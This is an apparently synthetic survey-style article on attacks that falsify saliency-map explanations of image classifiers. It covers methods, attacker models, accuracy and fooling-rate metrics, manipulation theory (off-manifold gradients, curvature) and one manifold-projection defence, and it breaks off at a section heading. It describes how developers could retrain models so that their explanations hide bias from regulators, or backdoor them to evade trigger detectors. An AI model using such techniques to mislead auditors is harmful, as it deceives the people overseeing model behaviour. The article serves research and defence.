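# Trade-offs between utility and stealth in attacks on explanations of image classifiers

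## Saliency maps, the attacks on them, and how cost and success are measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat and dog, or healthy lung and pneumonia. The network learns a very large number of numerical weights from labelled examples, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction off those weights. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which compute how much each part of a picture mattered to a trained classifier's prediction. The result is usually a saliency map, an image-shaped set of scores displayed as a heatmap on top of the picture.

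An attacker who can alter the picture, the training data or the classifier's weights can often make a saliency map highlight pixels that had little to do with the prediction, or hide the pixels that decided it. Such an attack may reduce the classifier's utility, meaning how well it still does its job on ordinary pictures. An attack has stealth if it is unlikely to be discovered. A loss of utility can reduce stealth, because a visible drop in accuracy might prompt the classifier's owner to look more closely.

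### From a picture to a prediction to a map

Write $x$ for a picture, as a list of pixel values, and $\theta$ for the weights. The classifier computes a vector $f_\theta(x)$ with one score per class, each between 0 and 1, and the prediction is the class with the highest score:

$$F_\theta(x) = \arg\max_c f_\theta(x)_c$$

An explanation method $h_\theta$ takes the same image and weights as the classifier and returns a saliency map. It runs separately on a trained classifier and does not affect the prediction. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), covers the main families of such methods. Three of these families recur throughout the research on attacks.

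**Input gradients** measure sensitivity: how much the winning score would move if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. With $l_\theta(x)_c$ for the raw score of class $c$, before the network converts raw scores into probabilities, the map is

$$h_\theta(x) = \left|\frac{\partial \max_c l_\theta(x)_c}{\partial x}\right|$$

A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the method keeps the largest of the three gradients, and software usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The method, also called SimpleGrad or Simple Gradients, needs little computation, but its maps look like scattered dots because a deep network's gradients change sharply from one pixel to the next. Another weakness is that a gradient shows how a small change to a pixel would affect the score, rather than how much the pixel contributed to it. SmoothGrad, a common remedy for the scattered dots, averages the maps of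 around 50 copies of the picture with slight noise added, so it needs about 50 times as much computation.

**Grad-CAM** works on a coarser level. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, passes the picture through layers of small filters, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the picture the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from the last convolutional layer, where the grid still corresponds to positions in the picture. It gives each map a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the cells of that map. Then it adds the weighted maps together and stretches the sum to the size of the picture:

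$$w_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)_c}{\partial a_{k,i}}, \qquad h_\theta(x)_c = \mathrm{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the set of grid cells and $a_{k,i}$ is the activation of map $k$ at cell $i$. Many implementations then set negative values to zero, a step that is not in Noppel's formula. The resulting maps are smooth blobs. In a ResNet20, a small network common in this research, the last grid for a 32×32-pixel picture has only 8×8 cells, so the whole map is interpolated from 64 numbers. Grad-CAM maps also depend on the chosen class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" highlights the dog and the map for "tabby cat" highlights the cat.

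**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic version of the rule, unit $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of the unit, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer up, and $R_k$ is the relevance that unit $k$ has to give away. Suppose a unit holds relevance 6 and two lower units fed it contributions of 2 and 1. They receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is the property that motivates the method, and at the bottom the pixels hold the whole of the original score. In practice people use different versions of the rule in different layers.

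Attack papers use "propagation" for different procedures, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) mostly stops the backward pass at a late layer and uses the coarse map there, which it reports is easier to manipulate than pixel-level LRP. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) uses a hybrid that follows Grad-CAM but takes its weights from relevance values instead of gradients. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) uses VisualBackProp, a gradient-free technique that approximates LRP by combining the activation maps of successive layers on the way back to the input.

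### Who relies on the maps

Developers use saliency maps for debugging. The standard example, which Noppel retells, is a classifier that recognised horses by the watermark of a horse photographer whose pictures were in the training data. Its test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pictures had the watermark too.

Regulators are a second potential audience for explanations. Heo and colleagues imagine a regulator who must approve an income-prediction system and checks its accuracy and fairness. The regulator can easily verify accuracy on held-out data, and would naturally use an explanation method to check whether the model relies on race or sex. A lazy developer who discovers such a bias could then retrain the model so that its explanations hide the bias, without removing it. This example uses tabular data, but the paper's main experiments use images.

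Fang and Choromanska describe a clinician who sees that the map for a chest X-ray highlights the spot an expert would mark, comes to trust the model, and uses its maps to guide further investigation. Some evidence suggests that maps do affect people's trust. Noppel cites an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest with the help of an AI app. Those who also saw Grad-CAM maps had better calibrated trust in the app, a benefit that depends on nobody having tampered with the maps.

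Security programs such as SentiNet and Februus use saliency maps to find backdoor triggers in incoming pictures. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Because the trigger decides the prediction, an unmanipulated saliency map tends to highlight it. An attacker who wants to evade these programs therefore has a practical reason to control the map as well as the prediction.

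### What the attacker can reach

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (2024), which organises the field, classifies attackers by what they can manipulate and what they want. It distinguishes access to the input, the model and the whole system. Noppel's thesis later makes training data a separate category.

An attacker with access to the **input image** adds a perturbation $\delta$ to it before the classifier receives it, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. The size of the perturbation is usually limited, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, as a proxy for whether people would notice it. A typical limit is 8/255 per colour value, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Other attackers can change a small patch by any amount, or must find one perturbation that works on every image.

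An attacker with access to the **training data** plants manipulated examples, and someone else trains the model. This access is limited because the attacker chooses the images and perhaps the labels but cannot change the training objective, which most attacks on explanations rely on changing. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger called the relevance of data poisoning to such attacks an open question.

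An attacker with access to the **model weights** can retrain the network for any objective. The attacker might be the developer, a company that trains models for others, or a stranger who uploads a finished model for download. Papers on backdoor attacks against explanations often use the term "poisoned" data but assume this stronger access. Noppel and colleagues state explicitly that their attacker controls the training process. A backdoor attack also requires a second kind of access later, because someone has to add the trigger to the image.

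An attacker with access to the whole system, such as its owner, can do even more. They could, for example, compute predictions with one model and explanations with another. Measuring how much accuracy such an attack loses is pointless, because the original model can still make all the predictions.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker can aim to change the prediction, aim to preserve it, or not care about it, and has the same three options for the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger derive three kinds of attack on explanations from these options. Noppel's thesis and *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) both add explanation-only attacks.

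| Goal | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | stays the same | changes |
| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays the same |
| Dual | changes | changes |
| Explanation-only | attacker does not care | changes |
| Prediction-only (ordinary attack, for comparison) | changes | attacker does not care |

The older literature uses more colourful names. In Noppel and colleagues' terms, a "red herring" is a dual attack, in which the false map leads the analyst away from the cause of the false prediction. A "full disguise" is an explanation-preserving attack, which changes the prediction but leaves the map looking normal. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) uses the same terms.

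Attacks that change the map also differ in what they try to change it into. A targeted attack aims for one fixed image, which in much of this research is a plain square that no genuine explanation would resemble. An untargeted attack pushes the map as far as possible from the original in any direction. Noppel and Wressnegger describe an intermediate case, the semi-targeted attack, in which the desired map depends on the original. For example, the attacker may want to invert the map, so that the important regions are dark and the unimportant ones bright. The right measure of success depends on the type of attack, because an untargeted attack has no target to measure a distance from.

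### Measuring the cost

**Clean accuracy** is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. It varies widely even before any attack. Noppel and colleagues start from a network with 91.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, while Heo and colleagues start from one with 72.4% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The cost of an attack is therefore the gap, in percentage points, between the clean accuracy of the attacked model and that of its baseline, the same model before the attack, on the same test images. When there are many classes, researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

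Noppel and Wressnegger turn this into a condition that an attacker has to meet. An attacked model $\tilde\theta$ is $\epsilon$-accurate relative to a benignly trained model $\theta$ if

$$\mathrm{acc}(F_\theta) - \mathrm{acc}(F_{\tilde\theta}) \le \epsilon$$

The definition does not fix the value of $\epsilon$, which matters a great deal. The same paper sets out a stricter condition based on agreement, the share of images on which both models predict the same class, right or wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of the images could disagree on as many as 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different images. But measuring agreement requires the original model, which an outside auditor will often not have.

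**Accuracy on triggered images** matters for prediction-preserving backdoors, where the trigger is supposed to change the map and leave the prediction alone. It should be compared with an unattacked model's accuracy on the same triggered images, because a trigger covers or distorts part of the picture and can confuse even that model. Fang and Choromanska, whose trigger for bird photographs is a photo filter called "nashville", measured this baseline. Their unattacked VGG19 network fell from 80.6% on clean pictures to 76.1% on filtered ones, and their ResNet50 from 81.7% to 78.6%. An attacked VGG19 that reached 75% on filtered pictures would therefore have lost about one point to the attack, but comparing it with the clean baseline would suggest a loss of more than five. Noppel and colleagues, whose trigger is a small square on 1.6% of the picture, give only the clean baseline of 91.9%, so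 their figures for triggered images may slightly overstate the accuracy lost to the attack.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, replaces accuracy when a model looks for several conditions at once. In the X-ray data that Fang and Choromanska use, each picture can show any of 14 chest diseases. Any given disease is absent from most pictures, so a model that always answered "healthy" would have high accuracy but detect no disease. For one disease, AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the disease gets a higher score than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fang and Choromanska average AUROC over the 14 diseases, and their unattacked model reaches 0.837. A drop of 0.01 in AUROC reflects worse ranking and is not equivalent to losing one percentage point of accuracy.

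### Measuring success

Where the attacker wants to change the prediction to a chosen class $t$, the standard measure is the **attack success rate**. In the version of Noppel and colleagues, with $x \oplus T$ for a picture that carries the trigger $T$ and $D$ for the set of test images $x$ with true classes $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\big|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq t \ \text{and}\ F_{\tilde\theta}(x \oplus T) = t\}\big|}{\big|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq t\}\big|}$$

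Both counts exclude pictures that already belong to class $t$. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures spread evenly over ten classes, this leaves 9,000. If those pictures were included, an unattacked model would still score around 9%, because it recognises most of the pictures in class $t$. The same formula works for perturbed pictures, with $x + \delta$ in place of $x \oplus T$. If the attacker accepts any wrong class, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked pictures that the model still classifies correctly, so a low value means the attack succeeded.

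The attack success rate is blind to the map. A dual attack with a rate of 100% may have failed completely on the explanation, so one needs a second measure for how far apart two maps are. The simplest is **mean squared error**. For maps $r$ and $r'$ with $m$ scores each,

$$\mathrm{MSE}(r, r') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (r_i - r'_i)^2$$

If both maps run from 0 to 1, the error lies between 0 for identical maps and 1 for complete opposites. An error of 0.084 could mean that every pixel is off by about 0.29, or that one pixel in twelve is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect. These two maps would look very different to a person.

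The **structural similarity index**, SSIM, is an attempt to get closer to what people see. It compares small windows of the two maps in their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(r, r') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{rr'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the two averages in a window, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{rr'}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. Noppel and colleagues convert SSIM into a dissimilarity, $\mathrm{DSSIM} = (1 - \mathrm{SSIM})/2$, so that low values mean similar maps, as they do for MSE.

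A distance also needs a reference map. For attacked pictures, the natural choice is the attacker's target map, and a small distance to it means the attack worked. For clean pictures, the natural choice is the original model's map, and a small distance means the attack barely changed the explanations. For an explanation-preserving attack, the original map is the reference in both cases.

Comparing distances across papers is risky even when the measure has the same name. Noppel and colleagues report some mean squared errors above 1, which is impossible for two maps on a scale from 0 to 1. They must have scaled their maps differently, so their errors aren't comparable with those from a paper that uses the 0-to-1 scale.

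### Fooling rates and their thresholds

An average distance of 0.1 does not tell the reader whether an attack half-worked on every picture or worked fully on half of them. Heo and colleagues therefore introduced the **fooling rate**, the share of pictures whose map comes close enough to what the attacker wanted:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{\, d(x) \in R \,\}$$

where $d(x)$ measures how far the map for picture $x$ is from the attacker's goal, $R$ is the range of values that count as success, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For an attack with a fixed target map, $d$ is the mean squared error and $R$ runs from zero up to some threshold.

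The fooling rate depends on the chosen threshold. If five attacked maps are at distances 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25 from the target, a threshold of 0.084 gives a fooling rate of 40%, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 80%. Both thresholds appear in the literature.

Heo and colleagues set one range of error for each type of attack and used it for all three of their network architectures and every explanation method. When the attack pushes the map towards the frame of the picture, for instance, any error up to 0.2 counts as a success. They chose the number by eye, watching the maps change during training and noting the error at which the change looked sufficient. They suspect that a fixed range did not suit every case. For one attack on a DenseNet121, the fooling rate was close to zero although some of the pictures showed visible fooling, and they attribute this partly to a conservative threshold.

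Fang and Choromanska responded by setting a separate threshold, from 0.08 to 0.35, for each combination of network, explanation method and type of attack. For targeted attacks on Grad-CAM, the threshold is 0.2 on VGG19 and 0.25 on ResNet50. For untargeted attacks on input gradients, it is 0.35 on VGG19 and 0.2 on ResNet50. They too chose the thresholds by eye, from randomly sampled pictures. Tailoring probably makes the assessment of each attack fairer, but it means that 90% in one row of their results can't be compared directly with 80% in another. It also lets the people who built the attack decide what counts as success.

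Hahnemann and colleagues used human judgments to choose the threshold for counting a map as fooled. Seven annotators sorted maps from two models into "close to the target" or "too distant", and the majority vote settled each label. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0.02 to 0.20 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one that best reproduced the human labels, measured by the geometric mean of the shares of fooled and unfooled maps classified correctly. The resulting threshold was 0.084 for a square target, 0.141 for a target that lights up the right half of the picture, and 0.132 for one that lights up the left half.

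This is the best-founded of the three procedures, but the quantity is still imprecise. Annotators agreed less on the left-half target than on the right-half one, although the two are mirror images and one would expect the same threshold and equally confident annotators for both. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for unanimity, was 0.45 for the left half, 0.70 for the right half and 0.73 for the square. The thresholds also apply to Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-10, and there is no reason to think that 0.084 would be right for the speckled maps of input gradients.

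It makes sense for the threshold to depend on the target, because an almost blank map differs from the target mainly in the pixels that the target lights up. If the target lights up half the picture, the error is close to 0.5, and any reasonable threshold rejects the map. But if the target is a square covering one sixteenth of the picture, the error is about 0.06, and the map would count as a success under a threshold of 0.084.

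Noppel and colleagues report the distances themselves instead of using a threshold. For one of their attacks, they also show the map at the 95th percentile, so that readers can see a nearly worst case and know that 95% of the maps are closer to the target. This doesn't give a single number to compare with other papers. A fooling rate is most useful when it is reported together with the distances.

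### Three senses of stealth

Papers call an attack stealthy for three different reasons, and an attack can have one kind of stealth without the others.

Stealth most commonly means **unchanged accuracy**. Fang and Choromanska call their attack stealthy because the model performs normally on clean validation data and so passes the standard test a user would run after downloading it. This meaning ties stealth to utility. Preserving accuracy is a challenge only for attackers who alter the weights or the training data, because perturbing individual images leaves the model and its clean accuracy unchanged.

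Stealth can also mean **unremarkable images**. For small perturbations, this means that people can't see the change. For triggers, it may mean that people see the change and think nothing of it. The white square with a black border that Noppel and colleagues paste into their pictures is easy to see. The triggers of Fang and Choromanska are visible too, but they are a popular photo filter and, for the X-rays, the faint moiré stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. An attacker who retrains a model to give false maps for every picture doesn't need to disguise the pictures, because they are unaltered.

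The remaining sense of stealth is **normal-looking explanations on clean images**. A backdoored model should give ordinary maps until the trigger appears, and attackers usually add a term to the training objective that keeps the clean maps close to the originals. Fang and Choromanska report a "correct rate", which is 100% minus the fooling rate on clean images. For a targeted attack, this counts a clean map as correct whenever it is far enough from the attacker's target, even if it no longer resembles the original map, so the distance to the original map is a better test. An attack designed to falsify every map lacks this kind of stealth. The developer in the example of Heo and colleagues can still avoid detection because the regulator has never seen the original explanations and so can't compare them with the false ones.

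## Why an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

To measure clean accuracy, a regulator checks which class scores highest on each test picture. A gradient-based saliency map shows how the scores would change if the picture were slightly different. Most of those slightly different pictures are in no test set, and most do not look like photographs, because changing pixels independently produces noise. A developer can therefore change the map by altering how the classifier responds to these pictures, without changing the prediction for any test picture. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

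### Raw scores that cancel out

The easiest way to change a map costs no accuracy at all. It exploits softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the raw scores $z_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number $t$ to every raw score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^t$, which cancels. The number can differ from picture to picture. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that this matters for explanations because a developer can add any function $t(x)$ to all the raw scores, changing the gradient of each by $\nabla t(x)$ without changing the predictions or the loss.

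*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. In the altered network, the raw scores depend strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorts maps computed from the raw scores but does not change maps computed from the probabilities. An auditor can therefore avoid the distortion by using the probabilities, but the convention is to use raw scores, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

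Some explanation methods give different maps for networks whose outputs are identical. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. The two networks give identical outputs and identical gradient maps. But Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel, gives different maps for the two networks, and so does a version of LRP.

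Neither trick can change the gradient of a probability, because two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every possible picture also have the same gradients. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance, meaning that models that compute the same function get the same explanation. To change a gradient map, an attacker has to make the two classifiers give different probabilities for some pictures, and this is easiest to do with pictures that never occur.

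### Two models that agree only on the data

Imagine pictures with just two pixels, which in every real picture are equally bright, so that $x_2 = x_1$. Brightness can be positive or negative, and the predicted class depends on whether the score is above zero. Compare two models:

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = -9x_1 + 10x_2$$

For a real picture with both pixels at 0.5, $f$ gives 0.5 and $g$ gives −4.5 + 5 = 0.5. They agree on every other real picture too. But the gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and the gradient of $g$ is (−9, 10). With absolute values rescaled so that the largest is 1, the map for $f$ marks only the first pixel, and the map for $g$ marks both, the second slightly more than the first. If every picture in a test set has two equal pixels, the models give identical outputs on the whole set, however large it is.

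Both models have the form $x_1 + k(x_2 - x_1)$, where the term in parentheses is zero on real pictures and $k$ can be any number. The gradient is $(1-k,\ k)$, so the choice of $k$ determines the map. Setting $k = 0$ gives $f$ and $k = 10$ gives $g$. With $k = 1$, the model is $x_2$ and its map marks only the second pixel, while the map for $f$ marks only the first.

In a sense the map for $g$ is correct, since the output of $g$ would change a lot if only the second pixel changed. But the map misleads someone who wants to know what drives the predictions on real pictures, where the second pixel never changes alone.

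Now suppose that the two pixels differ slightly, $x_2 = x_1 + e$. Then

$$g(x) = -9x_1 + 10(x_1 + e) = x_1 + 10e$$

while $f$ is still $x_1$. If $x_1 = 0.3$ and $e = -0.05$, the score of $g$ is −0.2 and the prediction flips. To see what this could do to accuracy, let $x_1$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let $e$ be +0.05 or −0.05 with equal chance, and let the sign of $x_1$ be the right answer. Then $f$ makes no mistakes, and $g$ is wrong on 25% of pictures. The model with $k = 1$ is wrong on only 2.5%, although its map is at least as misleading. The hidden cost therefore depends on how steeply the model rises and falls away from the real pictures.

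An ordinary accuracy test reveals the loss of accuracy if the test pictures contain the same small differences. If the test pictures are cleaner than the customer's, for instance because the customer has a noisier camera, the loss appears only once the model is in use.

Anders and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank decides on loans from gender and income. Its model weights gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1, and a gradient explanation reveals this. The bank then includes a third feature, taxes paid, which is always exactly 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is always zero, so every decision stays the same, but the explanation now gives large weights to the two financial features and makes gender look negligible. This particular model would probably fail on real tax records, because incomes in the example are scaled to run from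 0 to 1, and an error of 0.001 in the taxes would shift the score by 1, more than the 0.9 that an applicant's gender adds or subtracts.

### From two pixels to whole pictures

A 32×32 colour picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Researchers think real pictures lie on a surface of much lower dimension inside the space of all lists, just as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. They call this surface the data manifold. Let $d$ be its dimension and $D$ the number of pixel values. In the two-pixel example, the manifold is the line $x_2 = x_1$, with $d = 1$ and $D = 2$.

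Anders and colleagues prove that an attacker's freedom grows as $d/D$ shrinks. Take any classifier $g$ whose gradients are bounded, and any target map $h^t$. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every picture $x$ on the surface,

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x),\, h^t(x)\big) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The proof splits the gradient at each real picture into two parts. The $d$ components along the surface are fixed, because $\tilde g$ has to rise and fall there exactly as $g$ does. The other $D - d$ components point away from the surface, where $\tilde g$ doesn't have to match $g$, so the attacker sets them equal to the target. With both maps scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, only the fixed components add error, each with a squared error of at most 1, so the average over all $D$ components is at most $d/D$.

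When the surface is curved, it is harder to show that one smooth function can have all these slopes at once. Near each real picture, Anders and colleagues add a slope to the old function in every direction that leaves the surface, in the same way as adding $k(x_2 - x_1)$. They then blend these local functions into a single function on the whole space.

Each image in MNIST and FashionMNIST has 28×28 pixels, or 784 in total. In a later experiment, the same researchers approximate the surface around each image with 30 dimensions. If the true number were 30, the bound would be about 0.04, and an error of that size can still be visible.

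The theorem rests on assumptions that matter for the question of cost:

- The real pictures must lie exactly on a smooth surface of low dimension. Anders and colleagues expect this to hold across a wide range of machine learning tasks. But sensor noise moves a photograph slightly off any such surface, and the theorem does not promise that the two classifiers agree there.
- The new classifier can be any smooth function. Nothing guarantees that a particular network design can represent it, or that training would find it.
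- The proof covers input gradients, Gradient × Input and a basic version of LRP in networks with ReLU units. It does not cover Grad-CAM, whose maps depend on activations inside the network.

### The image experiments

Since nobody can write down $\tilde g$ for a real network, Anders and colleagues train it. They start from a finished classifier and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

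over the training pictures $x_i$. The first sum keeps the outputs close to those of the original model, and the second pulls every map towards the target, a picture of the number 42. The weight $\gamma$ is 4. For CIFAR-10 they use a VGG16 network, and for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes) a small convolutional one. One of the methods they attack is new here: Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference picture to the real one.

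The manipulated maps looked like the target on test pictures too, with a structural similarity of about 0.8. For the three gradient-based methods, a single manipulated model was enough to fool them all. Clean accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Method under attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Input gradients | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
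| Gradient × Input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and colleagues summarise the change in accuracy as about 0.2 percent. That is fair for MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the largest loss is 0.24 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 the losses range from 0.39 to 0.94 points, or up to 94 of the 10,000 test images. The outputs also changed much more on CIFAR-10. For the attack on input gradients, the mean squared error between old and new probabilities was about 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on FashionMNIST.

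The attack had a small effect on the predictions, although the theorem allows it to have none. This could be because the network cannot represent the ideal function, because training stopped short of it, or because the test pictures lie slightly off the surface. The experiments do not separate these causes.

One repair that follows from the theory is to remove the part of each map that points away from the surface. In the two-pixel example, this turns both (1, 0) and (−9, 10) into (0.5, 0.5), so the two models get the same explanation. Doing this for real pictures requires an estimate of the surface. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fit a flat patch through each picture's nearest neighbours in the training data. For CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours are too different from the picture, they train autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct pictures,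 and use them to estimate the directions of the surface. This took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors.

On all three datasets, the repaired maps of the original and manipulated models looked much alike. The repaired maps were also considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary maps when the researchers trained a model to target them directly. The researchers still expect the method to be difficult to use on ImageNet and to require a lot of computation.

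### When the attacker changes the picture instead

An attacker who cannot change the model's weights has to alter the image slightly, so that the outputs stay the same but the gradient changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give a geometric explanation of why such alterations exist.

All the pictures to which the classifier gives the same score for the winning class, say 0.9, form a level surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. This surface is separate from the data manifold, and most pictures on it are not real photographs. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the surface because it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. When the attacker moves the picture along the surface, the score stays at 0.9, but the gradient turns as the surface bends.

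How far the perpendicular to a level surface turns depends on the surface's curvature. If the surface were a circle of radius 10, moving 0.1 along it would turn the perpendicular by about half a degree. If the radius were 0.1, the same move would turn it by 57 degrees. Small perturbations change explanation maps drastically in practice, so Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the level surfaces of real networks must be strongly curved.

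They turn this into a bound. Let $h$ be the gradient map scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby pictures on the same level surface. Then

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\kappa_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0)$$

Here $\kappa_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ describes how sharply the network's units switch on. In a network built from ReLU units, the usual kind, the level surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. With smoother units, $\beta$ is finite and the bound is informative, which is why the same paper proposes smoothing as a defence.

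Two pictures can look nearly identical and still be far apart along a curved surface, because the path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. The bound is only an upper limit on how much the map can change. High curvature makes a large change possible, but experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can find one and steer it towards a chosen target. In the ImageNet experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, every perturbed picture kept its class. The theorem covers only gradient maps, but attacks on LRP also worked, and the researchers suspect that something similar holds for LRP.

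### One training objective for two goals

An attacker who retrains the network has to look after predictions and maps at the same time. The usual way is to add the two goals into one training loss. In the form that Noppel and colleagues use, the loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) = (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\; \mathrm{dist}\big(h_\theta(x),\, r_x\big)$$

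The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. The second is the distance between the current map and the map $r_x$ that the attacker wants for this picture. For a backdoor, $r_x$ depends on whether the picture contains the trigger.

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary training, and at 1 the labels have no effect. In between, $\lambda$ sets how much each goal counts. Suppose one set of weights has a classification loss of 0.30 and a map distance of 0.20, and another has 0.34 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 0.290 and 0.311, so training favors the first set, which has the lower classification loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.250 and 0.195, so training favors the second, which has the smaller map distance. The totals are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.21.

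If training always found the best possible weights, raising $\lambda$ would never increase the map distance or reduce the classification loss. Real training only gets near the best weights, so measured results can deviate from this rule. The rule also doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost with each increase in $\lambda$. If the theorem of Anders and colleagues described real networks perfectly, the attacker could match nearly the whole target map without losing accuracy, and beyond some point $\lambda$ would hardly matter.

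Other papers write the loss differently. Heo and colleagues leave the classification loss unweighted and put a weight only on the map term, as Anders and colleagues do with $\gamma$. Dividing the formula above by $1-\lambda$ gives the same form, with a map weight of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so a $\gamma$ of 4 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.8. The weights still aren't comparable between papers, because the distances have different scales. Anders and colleagues also compare the outputs with those of the original model instead of the true labels. This trains the new model to repeat the original's mistakes, which should help it pass a check that measures agreement between the two.

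The natural way to measure the trade-off would be to retrain the same network with many values of the weight and plot accuracy against map distance. Published sweeps like this are hard to find for image classifiers. Heo and colleagues list one weight for each combination of attack and network, from 0.25 to 15. They used the largest weight in the DenseNet121 attack whose fooling rate was close to zero, so a high weight evidently does not guarantee success. Their results do not form a trade-off curve because the network, the explanation method and the learning rate change along with the weight. Anders and colleagues repeated one experiment with $\gamma = 9$ to check that their repaired maps remained robust, but they do not report its accuracy.

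In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a weight to combine the same two goals for time series, such as heart recordings, and analyze how sensitive their attack is to its settings. The attack changes the input but not the classifier, so it cannot show how much clean accuracy an image classifier would lose through retraining.

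One result suggests that the trade-off becomes steep when an attack targets SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture. When Heo and colleagues tried this, the classifier lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy before the false maps looked convincing. They explain that two decision boundaries can classify the same test pictures equally well and have very different gradients at those pictures, but it is harder to control the gradients in a whole neighbourhood around each picture.

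### Why ReLU networks need a smooth substitute

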